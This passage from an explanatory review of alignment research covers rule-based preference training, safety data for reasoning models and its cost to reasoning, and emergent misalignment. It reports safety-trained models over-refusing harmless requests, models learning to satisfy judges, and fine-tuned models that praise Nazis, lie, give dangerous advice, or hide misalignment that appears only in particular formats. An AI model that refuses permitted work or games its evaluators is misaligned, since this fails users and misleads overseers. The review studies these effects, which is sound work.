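5. A judge model compares the answer with the rules. The first three rounds produced no violation. In the fourth, the judge finds a minor one, because the answer does not explicitly set out a long-term strategy for the clinic.
6. The defender's answer becomes the rejected response. The model that will be trained receives the same prompt together with the rules, and its answer becomes the preferred one.

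If five rounds pass without a violation, the search ends and produces no pair. After a success, the attacker and defender swap roles to keep the attacks varied. A successful search costs about 3.8 cents, so the successful searches for a dataset of 277 to 720 pairs cost roughly $11 to $28.

The violation in this case is doubtful, because the defender's answer has a section on long-term sustainability that considers community trust and the clinic's mission. The judge is instructed to be strict and to flag violations when in doubt, so some rejected responses are probably quite good. The defender's prompt also contains only a request for a helpful, safe and responsible answer, not the rules. The pair therefore contrasts a response from a model that was given the rules with one from a model that wasn't, much as Google DeepMind's pairs did.

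A few hundred pairs like this could teach a model to add a long-term plan to every answer, for the same reason that Gemini learned to question every request. Wang and colleagues checked that the prompts used varied wording and that the two responses in each pair were similar in meaning, but neither check would detect this habit.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, describes a method for predicting what a preference dataset will teach a model. Goodfire runs the dataset through a model before training and examines which concepts the model represents internally. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives the full method. Goodfire reports that its predictions of what DPO would strengthen or weaken explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned. In the roughly 260,000 pairs behind the Olmo models, it found examples that taught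 models to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction, and others that taught them to invent web links. It could correct the first problem but only partly reduce the second.

The conversion into rules also loses context. One published rule tells the model to say untrue things when a reasonable user would not expect the truth, which was presumably meant to permit fiction and jokes. Wang and colleagues also rank the rules in their own order, with rules about the AI's identity above rules about final checks. The rule against encouraging self-harm is among the final checks, so it ranks below a rule against implying that the AI has a body. These two rules will seldom conflict, but the example shows how easily a mechanical ranking can differ from a company's actual priorities.

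### Compliance, refusals and general ability

Wang and colleagues trained each model separately on each of the ten specifications. Compliance rose in all 30 cases, by between 0.02 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average compliance score and, for the other tests, the range across the ten trained versions. FalseReject measures how often a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, so higher is better. The XSTest score is the rate of over-refusal, so lower is better.

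| Model | Mean compliance | FalseReject | XSTest over-refusal | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.73 → 0.80 | 61% → 76–83% | 28% → 25–28% | 12% → 12–22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 → 0.93 | 64% → 78–86% | 51% → 31–36% | 14% → 15–20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.83 → 0.92 | 39% → 44–75% | 51% → 27–36% | 14% → 14–27% |

The models' gains in compliance did not come from refusing more requests. On a separate test of unsafe requests, they gave fewer unsafe responses in most cases and no more in the rest. Every version scored higher on conversation, and the same or higher on factual questions.

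It is less clear that the rules caused these improvements. Before the preference training, every model went through SFT on about 4,000 examples from Alpaca. These examples contain only harmless requests, so they could have reduced over-refusal without the rules. To separate the two effects, the table would need a row for models trained only with SFT.

The tests of general ability are also weak. Most scores move in steps of 1.69 points, which implies about 59 questions per test. At that size, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points in either direction. The starting scores on IFEval are strangely low for models already trained to follow instructions, since 12% is 7 correct answers out of 59. Something in the test's set-up probably lowered the original models' scores. Training may have reduced this effect, for example by making their answers shorter, without making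 the models more capable. These results suggest that SpecAlign did no obvious damage, but they can't rule out a moderate loss of ability.

### A model as the judge of compliance

GPT-4o-mini rated each response on every rule to produce the compliance scores. Two doctoral students checked a sample, and their majority view matched the model's scores 96.9% of the time. But the students saw those scores and only had to say whether they agreed, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the responses themselves.

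In another check, two students and GPT-5.2 independently assessed whether the preferred response in a pair followed the rules and the rejected one broke them. They agreed on 95.6% of pairwise comparisons. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as separate from the judges that built the data, yet its cost breakdown lists GPT-5.2 as the model used for those judges.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement. Three frontier models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. The scenarios were harder than most of SpecAlign's because they were designed to set one value against another, and the judges had to apply the whole document instead of about ten rules. Still, this task is closer to what a company would need from an automated judge.

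A judge can also apply a rule too literally. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined a Model Spec rule about preventing imminent harm that tells the model to give generic advice and a disclaimer. Judges marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save a life.

If a judge is equally harsh before and after training, much of its bias cancels out when the two scores are compared. The larger risk is that a model learns what judges look for. SpecAlign used one model's interpretation of the rules to create training pairs and another's to score the tests. If both judges reward an explicit mention of long-term goals, a model can raise its score by adding one. A test like Google DeepMind's audit, in which an opponent spends several turns trying to get the model to break a rule, would be harder to pass this way.

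### Examples and pairs compared

Wang and colleagues got their best results with one part SFT data to three parts preference data, and their worst with SFT alone. The SFT data appear to have been the Alpaca examples, which are unrelated to the rules, so this result may not contradict Google DeepMind's verdict. A fair comparison would require training one model on SpecAlign's preferred responses alone and another on the full pairs. Google DeepMind made nearly that comparison, so its result is more relevant to the choice between examples and pairs, even though the company reported it informally.

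SpecAlign's other comparisons are more useful. On Llama, DPO gave higher compliance than GRPO and RLOO, two RL methods trained on the same pairs. It also did better than SPIN and DebateGPT, which generate their own data through self-play or debate. Removing the pool of past attacks, the role swapping or the multi-agent search lowered the score, but every reduced version still beat the original model. So the elaborate search seems to help, but much simpler data drawn from the rules also works.

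All three models had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so a few hundred pairs only had to adjust this existing behavior. The paper's appendix describes a warm-up stage that used 2,000 preferred responses, more than any single specification's dataset contains, so the models may also have trained on pairs from other specifications.

Wang and colleagues present SpecAlign as a way to adapt a model quickly when a company changes its rules. Their experiments don't quite test this, because they trained the original model afresh for each specification. A company would often want to update a model that had already learned the old rules, and it would need to know whether the new pairs could remove old behavior as well as add new behavior.

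## Safety training of reasoning models and its cost to reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers often make one by training an existing chat model further on mathematics, code and science, which tends to undo some of its safety training. About a thousand synthetic examples can restore the model's refusals, but researchers disagree about how much reasoning ability it loses as a result. For the same dataset, published estimates of the loss range from about 1 to 17 percentage points.

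### Why reasoning training weakens safety

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct with three reasoning models from the same family. The original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions. The figure was 60.4% for s1.1-32B, 50.7% for a model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model, and 29.5% for LIMO-32B. This increase does not require much data, since s1.1 and LIMO each learned to reason from about 1,000 examples or fewer.

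One likely reason is that reasoning data consist of problems to solve, so the model gets almost no practice at refusing to answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reasoning models often have the knowledge to recognise a harmful request but fail to use it while solving a complex task.

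In a transcript from Huang and colleagues, a user asks what "the f word" is in Spanish, and s1.1-32B goes through one candidate after another for more than 700 words before it settles on an answer. The published parts of its reasoning never address whether it should answer. Many people would call this question harmless, but the same omission is dangerous when a user asks how to hurt someone.

### Building STAR-1

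STAR-1 is a dataset of 1,000 examples meant to repair this damage. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built it in five steps:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 existing sources. They removed near-duplicates and anything that closely resembled a test question, which left 40,961.
2. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o then sorted the requests into these categories.
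3. DeepSeek-R1 received each request together with the relevant policy, and wrote a chain of thought and an answer.
4. GPT-4o gave each result three scores out of 10, for safety, for applying only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning that matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.
5. A program repeatedly removed an example from the most over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

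In one example, a user wants to know where some witnesses live in order to threaten them. In its chain of thought, the model identifies the harassment policy, recalls that the first section requires a refusal, and considers whether to offer an alternative. It then gives a short refusal. The training example leaves out the policy, so the model has to learn to recall the rules, much as Claude had to learn from responses after Anthropic had deleted the instruction that guided them.

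Wang and colleagues used SFT to train five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. The table shows one average for four safety tests and another for five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| R1-distilled model | Safe responses, before → after | Reasoning accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2% → 43.0% |
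| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8% → 76.1% |

On average, safety rose by 40.0 points and reasoning fell by 1.1. The reasoning averages are noisy because one of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single question moves the average by two thirds of a point. Some scores on individual tests changed more than the average. The 14B model lost 5.5 points on both GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and HumanEval, but it got one more AIME question right.

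Which examples were used seems to have mattered more than how many. The 7B model gave safe responses 93.3% of the time after training on STAR-1, but 83.9% after training on 1,000 examples with an average score of 7.7. It gave safe responses 70.6% of the time after training on all 40,000 examples of SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose reasoning does not cite policies.

Including the chain of thought in the training examples also helped reasoning models, which already use that format, but not Qwen 7B Instruct, which answers directly. Without the chain of thought, the 7B reasoning model's safety score was 79.2%. Qwen 7B Instruct scored 93.8% with it and 97.5% without it.

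STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and models trained on it began to refuse harmless requests that looked similar. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the requests, and added up to 915 of them, with helpful answers, to the training data. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless borderline questions answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. A similar remedy reduced Tülu 3's wrong denials.

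### A much larger loss

Huang and colleagues found that safety training could greatly reduce reasoning accuracy. They trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, and separately on 1,000 examples of their own, called DirectRefusal. In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought is the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers to 30.8% and lowered average reasoning accuracy from 63.4% to 56.3%. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8% but lowered accuracy to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of Qwen-32B-Instruct, which had never had the reasoning training. They named this trade-off the safety tax.

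Xie and colleagues, whose team included the first author of *Safety Tax*, then tested STAR-1, DirectRefusal and R1-ACT on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. R1-ACT is a set of 959 examples in which the model first assesses whether a request is harmful. The table includes their remedy, in which the model restates the examples in its own words before training on them. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems and one of the four tests in the reasoning average.

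| Training data for s1.1-7B | Safe responses | Reasoning accuracy | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 57.8% | 81.4% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 40.7% | 54.3% |
| STAR-1, restated | 98.1% | 44.1% | 64.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| DirectRefusal, restated | 96.3% | 48.7% | 65.6% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| R1-ACT, restated | 98.4% | 42.3% | 59.0% |

Training on STAR-1 therefore lowered s1.1-7B's reasoning score by 17 points, compared with 3 points for the R1-distilled model of the same size. The learning rate may explain the gap. Both teams made five passes through the data, but Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, five times as high as that of Wang and colleagues, so each step could change the model much more.

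The models also differ. DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the STAR-1 examples and the text from which the R1-distilled models learned to reason, so those models had already been trained on text in this style. The reasoning ability of s1.1 may also be more fragile because it rests on so few examples. In *Safety Tax*, training on SafeChain, whose responses came from a 70B R1-distilled model, lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's 32B model by only 1 point, while s1.1 lost 7 points and LIMO lost 8. Huang and colleagues guessed that data close to a model's own style harms its reasoning less. But SafeChain also made DeepSeek's model only slightly safer, reducing its rate of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%.

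Some of the loss may come from the evaluation by Xie and colleagues, which limited every response to 5,000 tokens, including the chain of thought. If safety training made a model think for longer, it would reach this limit more often and score lower even if its ability hadn't changed. Their scores for other models also look odd. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 19.2% of MATH500 problems in their evaluation and 65.2% in that of Wang and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, s1.1-7B scored half as high as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although s1.1-7B is the reasoning version of that model.

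A third team, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), also applied STAR-1 to R1-distilled models in *SAVeR²* and found losses of 2.5 points at 1.5B, 4.0 at 7B and 4.7 at 14B. These losses are larger than those Wang and colleagues reported, but far below 17 points. STAR-1 probably does reduce reasoning scores by a few points in models like these, and most of the rest of the 17-point loss comes from the particular model, training settings and evaluation.

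### Restating the examples

Xie and colleagues first prompt the model they will train to rewrite each chain of thought and each answer from the original dataset in its own words. A program then checks each rewrite. It keeps the original text if the rewrite reaches 5,000 tokens without finishing or contains words such as "rephrase", which suggest that the model is commenting on the rewriting task.

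The changes can be tiny. In one DirectRefusal example, a user asks how to sell weed online. The original chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", is restated as "For safety, I must not answer this question." The new answer is still a refusal but includes suggestions for legal online businesses. Across the dataset, changes like these raised the MATH500 score from 10.2% to 65.6%.

Xie and colleagues attribute the recovery to a smaller distribution shift. To test this, they increased the proportion of restated examples in a set of 600 from none to all. The trained model's answers to MATH500 problems became more similar to the original model's, and reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. In another experiment, they increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600. The answers became less similar, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Training on 600 original examples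 gave 29.0% accuracy in the first experiment and 16.4% in the second, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the change within each experiment is much larger than that difference.

Refusals of mathematics problems could account for much of the drop in accuracy, which would be a simpler explanation than a loss of reasoning ability. In DirectRefusal, all 1,000 chains of thought are the same sentence, and a model that sees it 5,000 times may start to produce it whatever the prompt. Xie and colleagues say that repeated refusal phrases explain why the trained models' answers overlap so little with the original model's. They measured that overlap on MATH500, so the models were apparently refusing some of the mathematics problems. A refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model can still solve the problem.

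Restating the examples makes them less repetitive and brings them closer to the model's own style. It recovered 30 points of reasoning with DirectRefusal and 21 with R1-ACT, whose harmful examples all end with the same sentence and an empty answer. It recovered only 3 points with STAR-1, where the reasoning was already varied. One would expect this pattern if repetition caused most of the loss in reasoning. Having a model from another family restate DirectRefusal could separate the effects of repetition and style, because it would add variety without matching the style of s1.1.

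Xie and colleagues also tried gentler training on restated DirectRefusal examples, training only a small adapter and lowering the learning rate to the one Wang and colleagues had used. The model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting point, so there was no safety tax. It isn't clear whether restating was still necessary. The comparison model, supposedly trained the same way on the original examples, has exactly the same scores as the untrained s1.1-7B on five of the eight tests, including all three in the safety average. Either this training had no effect, which would be strange given how well the dataset works otherwise, or the reported scores are from an untrained model.

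### Ten examples are enough for refusal

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each dataset. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. They conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has, which is the superficial alignment hypothesis applied to refusals.

Ten examples cannot have taught the model what is harmful, so that part of the conclusion seems right. But a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, and these models became somewhat too quick to refuse. The table shows how often they answered XSTest questions that look dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a computer process.

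| Dataset | Harmless questions answered, 10 examples | Harmless questions answered, full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Before training, s1.1-7B answered all of them. The full R1-ACT dataset did best, probably because 100 of its examples are harmless requests that the model recognizes as harmless in its chain of thought and then answers. The ten examples drawn from it were all harmful requests. Training on a few harmful requests can therefore teach a model to refuse without teaching it when refusal is appropriate.

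### Measuring how far a model has moved

If distribution shift causes the loss, a measure of the shift should predict it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as $P$ puts more weight on outcomes that $Q$ considers unlikely. Suppose a model has only two ways to refuse. It writes "I can't help with that" 90% of the time and "I must decline" 10% of the time. After training on another model's refusals, it uses each phrase half the time. With the new model as $P$ and the old one as $Q$, the divergence is

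$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

If training had reversed the original preference, so that the model wrote "I must decline" 90% of the time, the divergence would be 1.76. The model is equally safe in all these cases, so the whole shift comes from wording. The order of $P$ and $Q$ also matters, since swapping them in the first case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51.

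Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used KL divergence to explain why RL makes models forget less than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar scores only by losing old skills, most sharply in mathematics.

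Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in a network small enough to train many times. They trained it first on pictures of digits and clothing, then on the digits alone, and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. An answer counted as correct if it was odd or even to match the digit, so for a picture of a 4, the answer 8 was as good as 4. RL rewarded any correct answer, whereas SFT taught one arbitrary choice among them. With either method, the KL divergence between the network before and after the further training, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models, it explained 71%.

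The two ways of refusing show why RL stays closer to the original model. RL trains on the model's own responses, and a reward for refusing scores both phrases equally, so it doesn't push the model to change which phrase it uses more often. SFT trains the model to copy whichever phrase is in the data.

SFT can also stay close to the original model with suitable data. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the small network on the correct answers nearest to what it already did, it forgot even less than with RL. SFT on the output of an RL-trained model caused about as much forgetting as RL itself. The source of the training data therefore mattered more than the method. These results are good evidence for the general idea behind restating safety examples, although none of the experiments involved safety.

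### A weaker writer with a more familiar style

To restate examples, a developer can use the model itself, as Xie and colleagues did, or a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared several possible writers in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of 23 equal-sized datasets, mostly about mathematics, and found that larger shifts went with more forgetting on other tests (a rank correlation of −0.85).

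Datasets differ in many ways, so they also prepared three sets of solutions to the same type of mathematics problem: DeepSeek-R1's full chains of thought, R1's final solutions alone, and correct solutions by the model itself. The closer the solutions were to the model's own output, the better the model did at both mathematics and coding after training on them. The three sets also differ in length and format, so closeness may not be the only reason.

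A small model is often too weak to rewrite examples well. When Koh and colleagues had small models rewrite tool-use examples, only about 60% of the results were correct, and 8.2% had lost their reasoning. They therefore had a somewhat larger model from the same family do the rewriting. This writer model received the question and the original solution and rewrote the solution. A program then discarded any version with a different final answer. The table compares writers from the same family with stronger ones from outside it, with scores averaged over student models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

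| Writer | Correct tool-use examples | Student's score, tool use | Student's score, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.1% | 55.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.8% | 60.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 95.8% | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.3% | 56.0% | 60.8% |

On average, the students learned more from the weaker writers in their own family, by 4.6 points in tool use and 2.5 in chemistry. The individual results overlap, so this shows only that a stronger writer isn't reliably better, not that the closest one always is. Gemini and Llama 3.3 likewise both learned better from their own answers.

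Restated examples reduced forgetting modestly. Across four sets of new skills, ordinary SFT lowered the average score on 14 other tests from 42.8% to 40.5%, while with restated examples the score was about 41.8%. An existing variant of SFT that limits the shift did equally well. The restated examples mainly helped the students learn the new skills.

Two further studies applied the idea to safety, without a fixed set of examples. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026), the model generates its own responses during training, and a frozen copy of it, also given safety guidance, provides target probabilities for every token. With the same amount of data, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on a fixed set of the model's own responses or on those of an outside teacher. The advantage was largest in small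 models, at 8.85 points for one with 1.5 billion parameters.

*EOPSA* (2026) found that about 80% of the loss in this kind of training falls on about 8% of the tokens. Much of the rest consists of changes in style that do nothing for safety but can damage general ability, so its method trains the model only on the tokens that matter for safety. This fits the example of the two refusals, where a model can change a lot without becoming any safer.

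### Protecting reasoning with reinforcement learning

RL should cost less than SFT if Shenfeld and colleagues are right. Sun and colleagues tested several RL methods on the R1-distilled models, including their own, SAVeR². It starts with a short round of SFT on just 100 requests from STAR-1, and then uses RL with four rewards for each response to a harmful request:

- The chain of thought explicitly assesses whether the request is safe.
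- Neither the chain of thought nor the answer contains harmful content.
- The answer follows from the safety assessment.
- The refusal offers useful and safe advice.

These rewards are called verifiable, but GPT-4o, rather than a program, assigns the safety scores, using notes that another model wrote for each request.

SAVeR² protects reasoning in two ways. It mixes in problems from mathematics, coding and other subjects, much as Google DeepMind mixed ordinary data with its synthetic chats. It also corrects each training step. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse, so the method removes the conflicting part:

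$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_s$ is $(1, -1)$ and $g_r$ is $(0, 1)$, the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is $(1, 0)$. The model still learns safety in the first direction but no longer moves against reasoning in the second. The guarantee holds only for very small steps and for the reasoning problems in the current batch, so reasoning could still get worse with larger steps or on other problems.

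The table gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. "Ordinary RL" refers to GRPO with a single reward for safe responses.

| Version of the R1-distilled model | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 45.9% | 65.5% | 73.4% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 43.5% | 61.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary RL for safety | 44.2% | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| SAVeR² | 47.4% | 64.8% | 73.8% |

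SAVeR² almost eliminated the measured loss in reasoning and raised the average safety score at 7B from 44.0% to 92.8%. Ordinary RL preserved reasoning clearly better than SFT at 14B, but at 7B it harmed reasoning almost as much as SFT did.

Which part of SAVeR² made the difference is less clear. In the 7B model, removing either the gradient correction or the reasoning data lowered the MATH500 score from 93.1% to 90.6%. On a coding test with 166 problems, the model solved about two fewer without the correction and about six fewer without the reasoning data. These differences are small enough that noise could explain some of them.

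Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On a test that grades the chain of thought as well as the answer, R1 already gave safe answers 94.6% of the time, but its reasoning was sound only 38.0% of the time. SAVeR² raised the rate of sound reasoning to 73.0%. The MMLU score fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.3%, but MMLU is a weak measure of long chains of reasoning. The training took 500 steps on 1,024 processors, a much larger job than 45 minutes of SFT.

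Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets more when it shifts further on a new task. The results of SAVeR² training complicate this rule. SAVeR² changed the models' token probabilities a great deal throughout responses to harmful requests, but very little on general requests. A model can apparently shift far on a new task and keep its other abilities if training also includes the tasks it should not forget. The experiments in *RL's Razor* did not include those tasks in training.

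As with STAR-1, the main remaining drawback is that the model refuses harmless requests. Before any safety training, the 7B model refused 5% of harmless borderline requests. A version trained for safety without such requests in its data refused 48%, and its scores match the 7B model's main safety scores. Adding such requests to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 22%, while the average on two safety tests fell from 99% to 96%.

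## How few examples undo or restore alignment

About a thousand worked problems were enough to weaken a model's refusals, and ten examples restored most of them. If so little data can change a model in either direction, an alignment gain from a small dataset may not last through the next round of training. That probably depends on the later training data. Researchers have tried harmful data, helpful data and data unrelated to alignment.

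### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on what is now the best-known harmful dataset, though it looks fairly minor. It consists of 6,000 requests for help with Python. The assistant answered each request with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

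They also trained two control models, one on the same requests with secure code and one on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for the flaws for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the classroom version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data, so the bad code alone did not cause the wider change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the classroom request gives the assistant a reason to write the code that involves no malice. This fits Anthropic's experience that a model learns more from an example than just the action shown.

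Dubiński and colleagues later found that training on the classroom control can produce some misalignment. When they trained GPT-4.1 on it and worded their test questions like the classroom requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

### How often it happens

In the original study, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions but only 6% of the time on 48 others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues had registered the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting.

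Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model twice on 5,400 examples of insecure code and twice on secure code, and had another model rate the trained models' completions of 240 neutral sentences from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure version scored. The last column gives the number of examples that version had seen at the last checkpoint without a significant effect.

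| Model | Added misalignment, two runs | Examples seen before a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 and 4.42 | 1,024 in both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 and 1.21 | 3,072 and 1,536 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 | 3,584 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base (671B) | 1.34 (not significant) and 2.29 | 4,608 |
| Qwen3-30B Base | 0.34 (not significant) and 1.00 | 4,096 |
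| Seven others | no significant effect | |

Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise that only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs. That may be a little too reassuring, since Llama's non-significant result was almost as large as Qwen3-235B's significant one. They advise stopping training early, because at the last safe checkpoint the models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. However, the lack of a significant effect at that checkpoint doesn't rule out a small one.

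Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and eight kinds of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after it, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven points of general ability, which may have inflated its score, and the adapter used for training reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Averaged over all eight models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers on the original eight questions, but it did raise the score for discrimination to 0.18. A model can therefore pass the usual test and still have changed.

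Training on bad advice generally causes more misalignment than training on bad code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts on other subjects. *Position* (2026), a critique of this field's methods, reports rates of 4.5% and 5.9% after training on harmless but odd preferences, about the same as some studies found with malicious code. Rates this low may therefore be weak evidence of malice in the training data.

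### The characters inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on wrong answers in eight other fields, from law to car maintenance, had the same effect as training on insecure code. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

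They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates the model's internal state $h$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognisable idea, and the number $a_i$ measures how active the feature is. From 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful training. They tested each by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's state, changing $h$ to $h + \alpha d_i$, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

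The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. These interventions are much better evidence that the feature plays a causal role than a correlation would be.

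Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches the model many characters, and that making one of the bad ones more active is an easy way to fit 6,000 bad answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to stories about villains and domination in ordinary web text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant directions before any harmful training. According to *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn just the narrow bad habit, but only with an added penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere, and that the broad solution is more stable.

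This explains how a small dataset can do so much damage. It is also an example of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the data mostly brought out something the model had already learned.

### Restoring alignment

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. Misaligned answers almost disappeared within 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples in total. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although the advice was unrelated to the insecure code.

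The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good data mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, without removing it.

Some of the speed of realignment may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. In their initial results, about 40 safe examples realigned the model, and more risky advice could not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again, and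 they report that the rapid realignment largely disappeared. However, one of their captions still describes quick realignment with matched lengths, so it is unclear how much slower it became.

Dubiński and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% or less of the usual questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. That is still low, but GPT-4o's rate was zero before any of this training.

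Mixing the good and bad data hid far more misalignment than training on the good data afterwards. With 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, the model looked almost perfectly aligned on the usual questions but misbehaved 22.3% of the time when it had to answer as a Python string. Good data seem to work better after the bad data than alongside them. General questions can miss most of the remaining misalignment, so a developer who repairs a model should also test it on prompts that resemble the bad data.

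### The elasticity argument

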